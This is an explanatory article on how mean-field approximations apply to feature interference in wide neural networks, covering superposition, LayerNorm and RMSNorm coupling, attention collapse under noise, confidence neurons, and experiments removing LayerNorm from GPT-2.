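# Mean-field explanations of feature interference in wide neural networks

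## What do mean-field approximation, superposition and normalization mean?

An artificial neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, one per unit (or neuron), from the previous layer's list. The number of units is the layer's width, which is in the thousands in large language models. The list is called the activation vector, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, search this space for features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, that the network represents as a direction.

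Features interfere with one another when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, because some of their directions then overlap and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. Most modern networks also divide each activation vector by a number that depends on all its units, so one strong feature shrinks the rest. In both cases, many influences act on one quantity. A mean-field approximation, an old method from physics, replaces these separate influences with their average effect, sometimes with random noise added. It works very well for some systems and badly for others.

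### The mean-field loop

The method comes from the theory of magnets. In the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1), every spin tends to align with its neighbours, which tend to align with theirs, and the whole tangle has to be solved at once. Praturu (2026), in *The Many Faces of Mean Field Theory*, writes each spin as its mean plus a fluctuation, multiplies out the interaction between two spins, and drops the one term in which two fluctuations meet. After that step the spins no longer interact. Each sits in an effective field that its neighbours' means produce. If every spin has $z$ neighbours, the coupling strength is $J$ and the inverse temperature is $\beta$, the mean spin $m$ has to satisfy

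$$m = \tanh(\beta z J m).$$

The unknown $m$ appears on both sides of the equation because the background that acts on a spin (right) must equal the spin's average response to it (left). When $\beta z J$ is at most 1, the only solution is $m = 0$. Above 1, two nonzero solutions appear, which means that the model magnetizes. As Praturu points out, we cannot use a theory that omits joint fluctuations to calculate how they behave, and the theory sets the correlation between any two different spins to zero.

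*Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren's introduction for interpretability researchers, describes the same loop in general terms. The background determines each small unit statistically, and the units together make up the background. Their example is a bakery, which depends on the economy. Closing one bakery would barely affect the economy, but closing all of them would certainly have a noticeable effect. "Statistically" means that the background determines only the distribution of outcomes for each unit, so a baker may still retire in any economy.

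Dmitry and Lauren say the success of mean-field approximation depends mostly on how many others each element interacts with. A particle in the sun's plasma is affected by the magnetic field of billions of others, so local fluctuations average out. They don't average out for a spin on a flat square grid, which has only four neighbours. The approximation can also fail when one element dominates. For example, a single price describes a local fuel market reasonably well as long as no one station dominates it.

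The sum of $n$ independent quantities, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $n\sigma^2$, because variances of independent terms add. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average and divides the variance by $n^2$, leaving $\sigma^2/n$. The typical fluctuation of the average is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sigma/10$ for a hundred terms and $\sigma/100$ for ten thousand. This tendency of an average of many terms to stay close to its expected value is called self-averaging.

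Now suppose every pair of terms has a small correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average becomes $\sigma^2/n + (1 - 1/n)\rho\sigma^2$, and the second part does not vanish as $n$ grows. With $\rho = 0.01$, the average of ten thousand terms still fluctuates by about $0.1\sigma$, ten times more than if the terms were independent. Unequal weights also increase the variance. If independent terms have positive weights $a_i$ that sum to one, the variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2$, so the effective number of terms is $1/\sum_i a_i^2$. This number is called the participation ratio, and it equals $k$ when $k$ terms share all the weight equally. If one term out of a thousand has half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about four. (These figures are illustrative, not results from the literature.) Mean-field reasoning thus needs many contributors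 of comparable size that depend on each other only weakly, and a large number of terms guarantees neither condition.

The units of a network are not independent, since they all receive the same inputs. But in a randomly initialized network of fixed depth, the correlations between units shrink as the layer widens, so an average over the $N$ units of a layer still has a variance of order $1/N$. Hanin's notes *Neural Networks* (2026) give a theorem for this result. Training can create correlations that do not shrink, and the theorem does not cover them.

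### Three averages with one name

Work on neural networks uses "mean-field" for at least three different averages, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

The oldest of the three concerns networks before training, when the weights are random numbers. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width, and each bias (a constant that a unit adds to its input) from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The total input to a unit is then a sum of $N$ random terms, and they replace it by a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance. For a single input to the network, one number per layer now suffices, the variance $q$, and it follows a recursion from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$:

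$$q^{l} = \sigma_w^2 \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\!\left[\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^{\,l-1}}\, z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2 .$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function that each unit applies and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Each layer supplies the background for the next. The average runs over all the networks that the random draw could have produced, with the input held fixed. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), which also calls this approach "signal propagation", raises the objection that the meaning of such expectations is unclear because one trains a single network, not an ensemble. Hanin's theorem answers part of this objection by showing that, in a wide layer, averages over the units of one random network are close to the ensemble value.

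A different average runs over the neurons of one network while it trains. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network whose output is the plain average of $N$ neurons' contributions. Its expected squared error splits into a constant, a term for each neuron and a term for each pair of neurons. Relabelling the neurons changes nothing, so the error depends only on how their parameters are distributed. Mei and colleagues therefore treat the neurons as a gas of particles with density $\rho$. A neuron with parameters $\theta$ moves downhill in the potential

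$$\Psi(\theta;\rho) = V(\theta) + \int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

in which $V$ rewards agreement with the target and $U$ penalizes overlap with what other neurons already contribute. The gas shapes the potential and the potential moves the gas, which is the loop again. They prove that ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the parameters a little after each example, follows this description closely when the number of neurons is much larger than the number $D$ of parameters per neuron and the steps are much smaller than $1/D$. Dmitry and Lauren use the term mainly in this sense, and have tried it out by training neurons one by one against a fixed background.

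*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) is the most recent use of the mean-field approximation and the one that applies most directly to interference. It studies a small trained network with fixed weights. An input switches on some of the features, and each active feature slightly disturbs the readout of the others. The paper treats the total disturbance as a random variable that has the same distribution for every feature and is independent of the feature's own value, then approximates it by Gaussian noise. The disturbance varies because different inputs activate different sets of features.

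Authors do not always mark these differences. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (2019) applies the term "mean-field analysis" to both random networks and the dynamics of learning within a few sentences. Readers have to check each time what is random and what is fixed. A theorem about random weights, for instance, does not directly describe feature directions that training has pushed apart.

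The phrase "infinite width" is also ambiguous, because a network has more than one infinite-width limit. Hanin compares two of them for a network with one hidden layer of width $N$, whose output is multiplied by $1/(\gamma\sqrt{N})$. At learning rate $\eta$, the output changes at a speed of order $\eta/\gamma^2$, and the input to each hidden unit at a speed of order $\eta/(\gamma\sqrt{N})$. With $\gamma = 1$, the learning rate has to stay of order one to keep the output from diverging, and the hidden units then move only by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or one percent of their initial scale at a width of ten thousand. In this kernel limit, named after the neural tangent kernel (the matrix that governs training there), the network becomes a linear model on top of its randomly initialized features. In the mean-field scaling, $\gamma = \sqrt{N}$ and $\eta$ is proportional to $N$, so the hidden units and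 the output both move by an amount of order one, and the network can form new features. According to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), for one hidden layer this scaling is equivalent, up to a symmetry, to the limit of µP, a recipe for scaling weights and learning rates that lets hidden layers learn at any width. The kernel limit leaves hidden directions close to their random initialization, so it cannot explain how training arranges features to limit their interference. Real networks are finite and belong to neither limit. Dmitry and Lauren reject the question of which regime a real model is in, and observe that some of its mechanisms resemble one limit and some the other.

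### Features that share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Write $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ on a given input, $w_i$ for its direction, and $W$ for the matrix with the directions as columns. Then

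$$h = Wf = \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

Only this last step is linear. The feature itself may depend on the input in a very complicated way.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some pairs must overlap, and this arrangement is superposition. The simplest way to read feature $i$ back is to take the dot product of the activation vector with its direction:

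$$w_i \cdot h = f_i\,|w_i|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, w_i \cdot w_j .$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is crosstalk. Crosstalk is one form of interference, which is any change in the readout of one feature caused by the presence of others. Features with $f_j = 0$ drop out of the sum, which is why superposition suits sparse features, meaning features absent from most inputs. But this also leaves fewer terms for a mean-field approximation to average over. The number of terms is the number of features active at once, which may be far smaller than the width of the layer.

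Overlap alone is not enough to define superposition, since any number of feature directions can fit in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore also requires that a single decoder, a rule that estimates the features from the activation vector, recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The survey also distinguishes superposition from neurons responding to several unrelated features, which can happen without it. For example, if two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the crosstalk is zero.

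Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network. The network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ as its reconstruction of $x$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $b$ is a list of biases. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network stored only the five most important features when the features were dense. When the features became sparse, it stored more than five, at first in antipodal pairs, which are two features that point in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features.

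Shi and colleagues work out such a pair by hand. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer has a single dimension, in which it stores their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$. Consider first a linear decoder, which may only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant. The covariance of $f_1$ and $h$ is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is twice that, so the squared correlation is

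$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The best linear decoder explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

A ReLU decoder reads $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If neither feature is on, or only one, both readings are exact. If both are on, they cancel to $h = 0$ and the decoder misses both, which happens with probability $p^2$. The expected squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$, and the share of variance explained is

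$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, so recovery approaches perfect as the features become sparser. The two formulas are equal at $p = 1/3$, and the ReLU decoder is the worse of the two for features more common than that. A linear probe, the usual tool for testing whether a network represents something, could therefore score 0.5 on a sparse feature that the next layer recovers almost without error.

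A mean-field approximation fails for the same pair because its conditions are not met. If we replace the intruding feature $f_2$ by its average, $p$, and estimate $f_1$ as $h + p$, the error is the deviation of $f_2$ from its mean. This error has variance $p(1-p)$, as large as the variance of $f_1$ itself, so the estimate explains none of the variance. (Shi and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows directly from their set-up.) Nothing averages out because the crosstalk has only one contributor, which is as large as the signal. The ReLU decoder succeeds because it uses two facts that averaging discards, namely that the crosstalk is always negative here and that it is usually absent.

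### Dividing by a shared number

The second source of interference is normalization layers, which engineers add to rescale activations and keep training stable. The three common kinds differ in which activations they use to compute the rescaling.

Batch normalization, which *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced, pools examples. During training a network processes a batch of $B$ examples at a time. For unit $i$, with value $a_i^{(b)}$ on example $b$, the layer computes

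$$\hat a_i^{(b)} = \frac{a_i^{(b)} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} a_i^{(b)}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(a_i^{(b)} - \mu_i\right)^2 .$$

Batch normalization computes a mean and a standard deviation across examples. It does this separately for each unit, as *Batch Renormalization* (2017) stresses, so one unit's values never enter another's statistics. After training, the network uses fixed values of $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, so the layer is an ordinary linear map and one feature can no longer change the scale of another.

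Layer normalization pools the other way. *Layer Normalization* (2016) proposed it as an alternative, and *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) describes it as the "transpose" of batch normalization: the statistics now come from all $n$ units of a layer on a single example,

$$\bar a_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \mu)^2},$$

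with a learned gain $g_i$ for each unit and usually a learned offset as well. Since it needs no batch, it also works on one example alone, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives as its convenience for language tasks. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, simplified it further. Their RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction of the mean:

$$\bar a_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}.$$

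LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree exactly when the mean of the units is zero. Before applying the gains, RMSNorm rescales every activation vector to length $\sqrt{n}$.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide every unit of a vector by the same denominator, which the network recalculates for each vector, both during and after training. Anything that lengthens the vector therefore shrinks each existing component in the output. This kind of interference is normalization coupling, and it can occur even when the feature directions do not overlap. It is also a case of global coupling, in which all units affect each other through one shared quantity, much like spins that respond only to the average of all the others, so its connectivity, at least, suits mean-field reasoning very well.

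Zhang and Sennrich made a similar assumption. They argued that the units of a layer often behave like independent draws from one distribution, so a sample of them should suffice to estimate the denominator. Their partial RMSNorm uses only the first 6.25% of the units. An English–German translation model trained about as well with it, scoring 22.6 and 23.1 on two test sets, against 22.4 and 23.7 with the full version. These are BLEU scores, which measure agreement with human translations. But they also found that the estimate was often inaccurate and that gradients could become unstable. A network that trains with a rough denominator may adapt to it, so the translation scores are weak evidence that the true denominator stays close to its average.

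The sum of squares under the root in normalization, $\sum_i a_i^2$, has one term for each of perhaps several thousand units. The crosstalk, $\sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, w_i \cdot w_j$, has one term for each other active feature. A mean-field approximation replaces the shared normalization factor with a constant, and the crosstalk with a simple average, with or without noise. These replacements may fail if some units in a trained network are far larger than the rest, or if features tend to appear together.

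## How does a shared normalization factor make features interfere?

Apart from its learned gains, RMSNorm turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ units into $\sqrt{n}\,x/|x|$, where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that LayerNorm does the same after removing the component of $x$ along the uniform vector, whose entries are all 1. They passed a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text through seven language models. In all of them except GPT-2 XL, the activation vectors were on average at right angles to the uniform vector before normalization, so there was almost nothing to remove. The function $y = x/|x|$ therefore describes the coupling in both kinds of layer.

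### The derivative of normalization

Since $|x| = \sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}$, increasing $x_j$ lengthens the vector at the rate $x_j/|x|$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{|x|} - \frac{x_i x_j}{|x|^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The term with $\delta_{ij}$ is the ordinary effect of a coordinate on itself. The other term is the coupling, and it is nonzero for every pair of coordinates that are themselves nonzero. The length of a vector does not depend on the choice of axes, so $i$ and $j$ can equally well stand for two orthogonal feature directions. Such features have no crosstalk at all, and they still interfere.

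Suppose feature A contributes a part of length 3 to the activation vector and feature B an orthogonal part of length 4. The vector has length 5, so after normalization A has size 0.60 and B has size 0.80. If B's part grows to 6, the vector's length becomes $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and A's normalized size falls to 0.45, although its original part still has length 3. Extrapolating from the derivative at the starting point, $-12/125$ per unit of B, would give 0.41. The actual drop is smaller because the coupling weakens as the vector gets longer.

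Normalization never changes the ratios within a vector, so the ratio of A to B is still 3 to 6 afterward. The interference therefore matters only for later steps that depend on absolute size. For instance, a ReLU unit that responds to A above a threshold of 0.5 would switch off when B grows.

The coupling also depends strongly on how large the intruding feature is. When $x_j = 0$ the coupling term vanishes, so a feature that is only beginning to appear has no effect to first order. An orthogonal part of length 0.5 lengthens a vector of length 5 by only 0.5%, but a part of length 5 lengthens it by 41%. (The numbers in these examples are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.)

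If we scale up the whole vector, every term in the derivative shrinks in proportion to $1/|x|$, so the same change affects the normalized output less when the vector is long than when it is short. Buehlmaier (2026), in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, studies networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and finds that LayerNorm inside the block works as an automatic gain control, making the block less sensitive to its input as the activations grow.

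### Attention heads that need only part of a vector

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps one vector per token. This is the residual stream, the running vector to which each attention and MLP layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between tokens and consist of several heads. Each head computes a query vector from the receiving token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token $t$ that it could read. The dot product of query and key is the score $w_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one,

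$$a_t = \frac{e^{w_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{w_{t'}}}.$$

The head then applies a linear map to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the receiving token's vector. Most current transformers normalize the vectors just before the attention layer computes queries, keys and values, an arrangement called Pre-Norm.

Many attention heads seem to need only part of what a vector contains. One example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier and the latest word is "Harry", the circuit predicts "Potter". One of its heads finds the previous token, which requires only positional information. A head in a later layer then matches the current word against the earlier head's output. In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) call an independent part of the vector a semantic subspace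 if it can fully determine where a head attends. They ask when a head can read one such subspace without interference from the others.

Suppose that a token's vector is a sum of three parts, $x = p + u + v$, where $p$ encodes its position, $u$ its own identity and $v$ the identity of the token before it. Without normalization, a linear map $M$ can extract $p$ exactly, provided that the subspaces are linearly independent, meaning that no vector in one of them is a combination of vectors from the others. They need not be orthogonal. With Pre-Norm the same map gives

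$$M\left(\frac{x}{|x|}\right) = \frac{p}{|p + u + v|}.$$

The map still removes the other two parts from the numerator, but no linear map can remove them from the denominator. The only way out is for the denominator to be constant. Its square is the sum of the three squared lengths plus twice the dot product of each pair. If the three parts can vary independently, Menary and colleagues conclude, each part must keep a fixed length, which puts it on a sphere, and the spheres must be orthogonal to each other. (Strictly speaking, a dot product that is nonzero but never changes would do no harm either.)

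This structure uses up dimensions. Five dimensions have room for a sphere in three dimensions and a circle in two, but not for two spheres in three dimensions each. Fixing the length of a part also removes one degree of freedom from it, so a one-dimensional subspace keeps only two permitted values, $+c$ and $-c$. This severely restricts features in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, which have one direction each and vary in strength. A sparse feature lengthens the vector whenever it appears. Therefore, no arrangement of directions can completely free sparse or graded features from normalization coupling. At best, a network can keep the disturbance small or have another component compensate for it.

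Menary and colleagues contrast Pre-Norm with QKV-Norm, which normalizes the queries, keys and values. QKV-Norm applies the linear map first, which removes the unwanted parts before the division, so the features only need to be linearly independent. In the numerical example, a head that extracts only A and then normalizes gets $3/3 = 1$, however large B becomes. However, this loses the length of A, since an A of length 5 would also give 1.

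### What noise on the lengths does to attention

With Pre-Norm, the score between a receiving token with vector $x$ and another token with vector $y_t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t}{|x|\,|y_t|},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights and the formula leaves out constant factors. Interference thus enters as a multiplicative factor. The factor $1/|x|$ is the same for all candidate tokens. It makes the head's attention sharper or more diffuse, but it cannot change which token has the highest score. The factor $1/|y_t|$ differs from token to token, so it can.

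To study the effects of interference, Menary and colleagues replace it with random noise on the lengths of the query, key and value vectors. They expect this noise to be Gaussian when there are many subspaces. This is a mean-field approximation with noise, because a single random number represents everything else in the vector.

How much the noise matters depends on how concentrated the attention is. When nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes to the queries and keys have no effect, because that token's score stays far above the others. Only noise on its value vector affects the output. When a head spreads its attention evenly, changes in the lengths of the keys generally alter the output in proportion to their size. However, these changes cancel across tokens if they are unrelated to the tokens' value vectors, an effect called self-averaging.

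Concentrated attention fails abruptly instead. If noise lifts another token's score above the winner's, the head switches to that token, and Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. Let $\kappa_t$ be the relative change in the length of token $t$'s key, and let $t^*$ be the token with the highest score. For positive scores and an undisturbed query, collapse happens when some other token satisfies

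$$\frac{w_{t^*}}{w_t} < \frac{1+\kappa_t}{1+\kappa_{t^*}}.$$

As another illustration, suppose that two tokens have scores of 50 and 46, so the first gets 98% of the attention. If the first token's key shrinks by 5% and the second's grows by 5%, the scores become 47.5 and 48.3, and the second token gets 69% of the attention. Keeping a head's keys far apart can prevent this. For keys of similar length and a query that points straight at the winning key, the approximate condition for collapse is that $\theta_t^2/2$ is smaller than $\kappa_t - \kappa_{t^*}$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the query and the competing key. If the relative changes differ by 0.1, only competing keys within about 26 degrees of the query can cause collapse.

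Menary and colleagues then trained small transformers to calculate sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846), one character at a time. Their main model had ten layers and a width of 512. To test how nearly Pre-Norm produces the constant length the theory requires, they compared the length of each vector a head attended to with that head's median, giving more weight to vectors that received more attention. They left out the first token of each sequence, which often had an unusual length. In the main model, 90% of the lengths were within 20% of the median, and in two variants within about 30%. The spread was wider with QKV-Norm, as the theory predicts, though only slightly in one of the variants.

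In the stability tests, the experimenters added artificial noise by multiplying the lengths of queries, keys and values in the trained Pre-Norm model by independent random factors. At a noise level of 11%, 1% of the concentrated attention patterns (those with at least 95% of the weight on one token) collapsed. The two variants reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5%. If we count only cases in which the attention was concentrated again after the switch, the main model needed 17% noise to reach that rate.

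Overall accuracy was much more sensitive to noise. Noise of 1% in all layers lowered the share of correct characters by 10% or more. Most of the loss came from heads with diffuse attention, while those with concentrated attention tolerated noise of a few percent. This agrees with the theory, but the model may also depend more on the diffuse heads, and Menary and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

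If the natural spread of lengths were just noise, the network's sensitivity to artificial noise would be hard to explain. For a Gaussian distribution, having 90% of lengths within ±20% of the mean implies a standard deviation of roughly 12% (my estimate, not a figure from the paper). A network that had learned to work with 12% random variation should be barely affected by another 1%. Its sensitivity suggests that much of the natural variation depends on the input in ways the network has learned to rely on. If so, independent noise is a poor model of the natural variation, even when it has the right size.

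Menary and colleagues did not directly observe one subspace disturbing another in a real circuit. They expected such disturbances mainly on inputs unlike the training data, where unfamiliar combinations of subspaces could produce unfamiliar lengths. QKV-Norm should then do better than Pre-Norm on such inputs, but it did worse. On sums of three, four or six numbers, as in training, the two designs were about equal, with 91.4% of characters correct for Pre-Norm and 91.0% for QKV-Norm. On sums of five numbers, Pre-Norm scored 87.5% and QKV-Norm 82.5%, and on sums of seven to nine, Pre-Norm scored 66.7% and QKV-Norm 46.8%. QKV-Norm also changes other things, and models using it developed far fewer heads with concentrated attention, so the comparison does not isolate interference. Still, it does not support the idea that normalization coupling is what limits generalization in this task.

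Later work on language models also suggests that the coupling does limited harm. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of the varying normalization factor. The models' predictions became slightly worse, whereas removing the coupling might have improved them if it had been seriously damaging GPT-2's circuits. This evidence is indirect, because a network trained with LayerNorm could have adapted to it.

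### How models use the coupling

A network can also use interference to compute. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that normalization can serve as a network's only nonlinear function, and that a network built this way can learn to classify handwritten digits. One operation it describes is folding. For points on a circle of radius 1, adding 2 to the horizontal coordinate moves $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and normalizing then sends both to $(1, 0)$. The point $(0, 1)$ moves to $(2, 1)$, and normalizing gives it a horizontal coordinate of 0.89. The new horizontal coordinate separates the two extremes from the middle, much as an absolute value would. If the original coordinate stood for temperature, a later layer could use this to tell "very hot or very cold" from "ordinary".

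A reader of the post compared LayerNorm to lateral inhibition in the brain, where active neurons suppress their neighbours. Another pointed to divisive normalization, a model from neuroscience that also divides each unit's response by the activity of others. Divisive normalization has a separate coefficient for each pair of units, whereas LayerNorm uses one denominator for all of them. A network can therefore use LayerNorm to scale down all features at once, but not to suppress one feature without suppressing the others.

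Some neurons in language models do this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, examines neurons in the last MLP layer known as confidence neurons or entropy neurons. After that layer, a final normalization rescales the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on any logit. The paper calls these directions an effective null space. Confidence neurons have unusually large output weights that point almost entirely into this space.

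Without normalization, a neuron that writes mainly into the null space of the unembedding matrix would have almost no effect on the logits. With normalization, the neuron lengthens the vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens hardly changes, but the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, goes up. In the numerical example, when the null-space part of the vector grows from 4 to 6, the differences between logits shrink to 75% of their original size. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits initially differ by 4, the probability of the more likely token drops from 98% to 95%.

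To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), both with the normalization factor allowed to change and with it held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it greatly reduced the effect of six confidence neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size. Attribution methods that treat the factor as a constant would therefore miss most of what these neurons do. The same pattern appeared in models from several other families, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

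One confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active in repeated text, where the induction circuit makes the model highly confident. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row and kept the neuron from rising above its average level during the repeat, the output entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activity during the repeat close to its level during the first pass.

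A mean-field approximation of the normalization factor would clearly go wrong for these neurons. A few units with large weights move the factor, so it is not simply the sum of many small contributions. They also move it in response to particular inputs, which independent noise cannot reproduce. Replacing the factor with its average would remove the signal these neurons send.

Baroni and colleagues made that replacement in GPT-2 Medium and identified the same three confidence neurons in both models. Fixing each neuron at its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The null-space explanation predicts this result, because a neuron that writes only to the null space of the unembedding matrix can affect the output only through LayerNorm. Fixing the neurons had a weaker effect in a control model that went through similar fine-tuning but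 kept its LayerNorm, so fine-tuning alone explains part of the change but not the complete disappearance.

GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. For the original model, the 2025 preprint gives an error of 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. One of these must be a misprint, but the error increased either way. The loss of the confidence neurons is an obvious possible cause, although according to the preprint the increase is too large for it to be the only one. The version published in 2026, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues), still lists the overconfidence as an open question. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient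 Inference* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) describes a method that phases out the normalization inside the transformer's blocks. By default, it keeps the final normalization layer, which confidence neurons depend on, to anchor the scale of the output.

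## Does normalization coupling average out in a wide network?

The squared length of an activation vector, $|x|^2 = \sum_i x_i^2$, has one term for each unit. If these terms are similar in size and depend on each other only weakly, their sum is self-averaging and stays close to the same value on every input. The normalization factor is then practically a constant. Dividing by a constant only rescales the vector, so the coupling disappears and no feature can shrink another.

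The length of a vector of $n$ independent Gaussian units with mean zero typically deviates from its average by a fraction $1/\sqrt{2n}$. That is 2.6% at a width of 768, as in GPT-2 Small, and 1.1% at 4,096, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

*Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) gives an intuitive argument that, in a wide transformer with random weights, the average of the squared activations is close to its expected value. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) proves under fairly general conditions that LayerNorm's mean and variance converge to fixed values in wide random networks, so LayerNorm becomes a fixed operation on each unit. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for transformers with a growing number of attention heads. These results concern random initial weights and a fixed input. A different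 input may have a different normalization factor, and a trained network of finite width may be far from the limit.

*Infinite Limits* also writes out LayerNorm's derivative, in which the coupling between any two units has a factor of $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. The coupling between features need not be small, because a feature usually spreads over many units that all change together when it appears, and $n$ effects of order $1/n$ can add up to an effect of order one. The coupling term therefore stays in the paper's formula for the gradient even in the limit.

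### Counting contributors

It is more useful to count contributions than units. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of orthogonal contributions, and that one of them carries a share $s$ of the squared length. Removing it changes the length from $|x|$ to $|x'|$, with

$$\frac{|x'|}{|x|} = \sqrt{1-s}.$$

With 100 equal contributions, $s$ is 0.01, and removing one shortens the vector by 0.5%, so the others are 0.5% larger after normalization. If a single contribution makes up half of the squared length, removing it shortens the vector by 29% and enlarges the others by 41%. These figures are simple arithmetic, not a published result. Width does not appear in the formula, so extra width reduces this effect only if it adds more contributions of comparable size.

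Normalization coupling may not average out in a wide network. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examines eighteen models from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and finds that participation ratios do not rise with model width in two subspaces of the residual stream that are closely tied to the models' predictions. This evidence is indirect because the ratios measure the number of directions in which activations vary between prompts, while normalization depends on the length of a single activation vector.

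Transformer layers also contribute unequally. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Removing one of these small contributions would barely change the normalization factor. A constant factor is therefore a reasonable approximation for most of the later layers, but it may be a poor one for the early layers.

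A component can contribute a lot to the length without making the normalization factor vary. If its contribution has the same size on every input, the factor can be constant too, even though removing the contribution would change the factor a lot. When the network runs undisturbed, only variation between inputs matters. A researcher who deletes a component also has to consider how much that component contributes to the length.

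### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the factor hardly varied, we could replace it with its average and the network would go on working as before. Baroni and colleagues tried this on all four sizes of GPT-2. In each normalization layer they replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$, which differs from token to token, with a fixed number $\bar\sigma$, the average over all tokens in a batch:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}.$$

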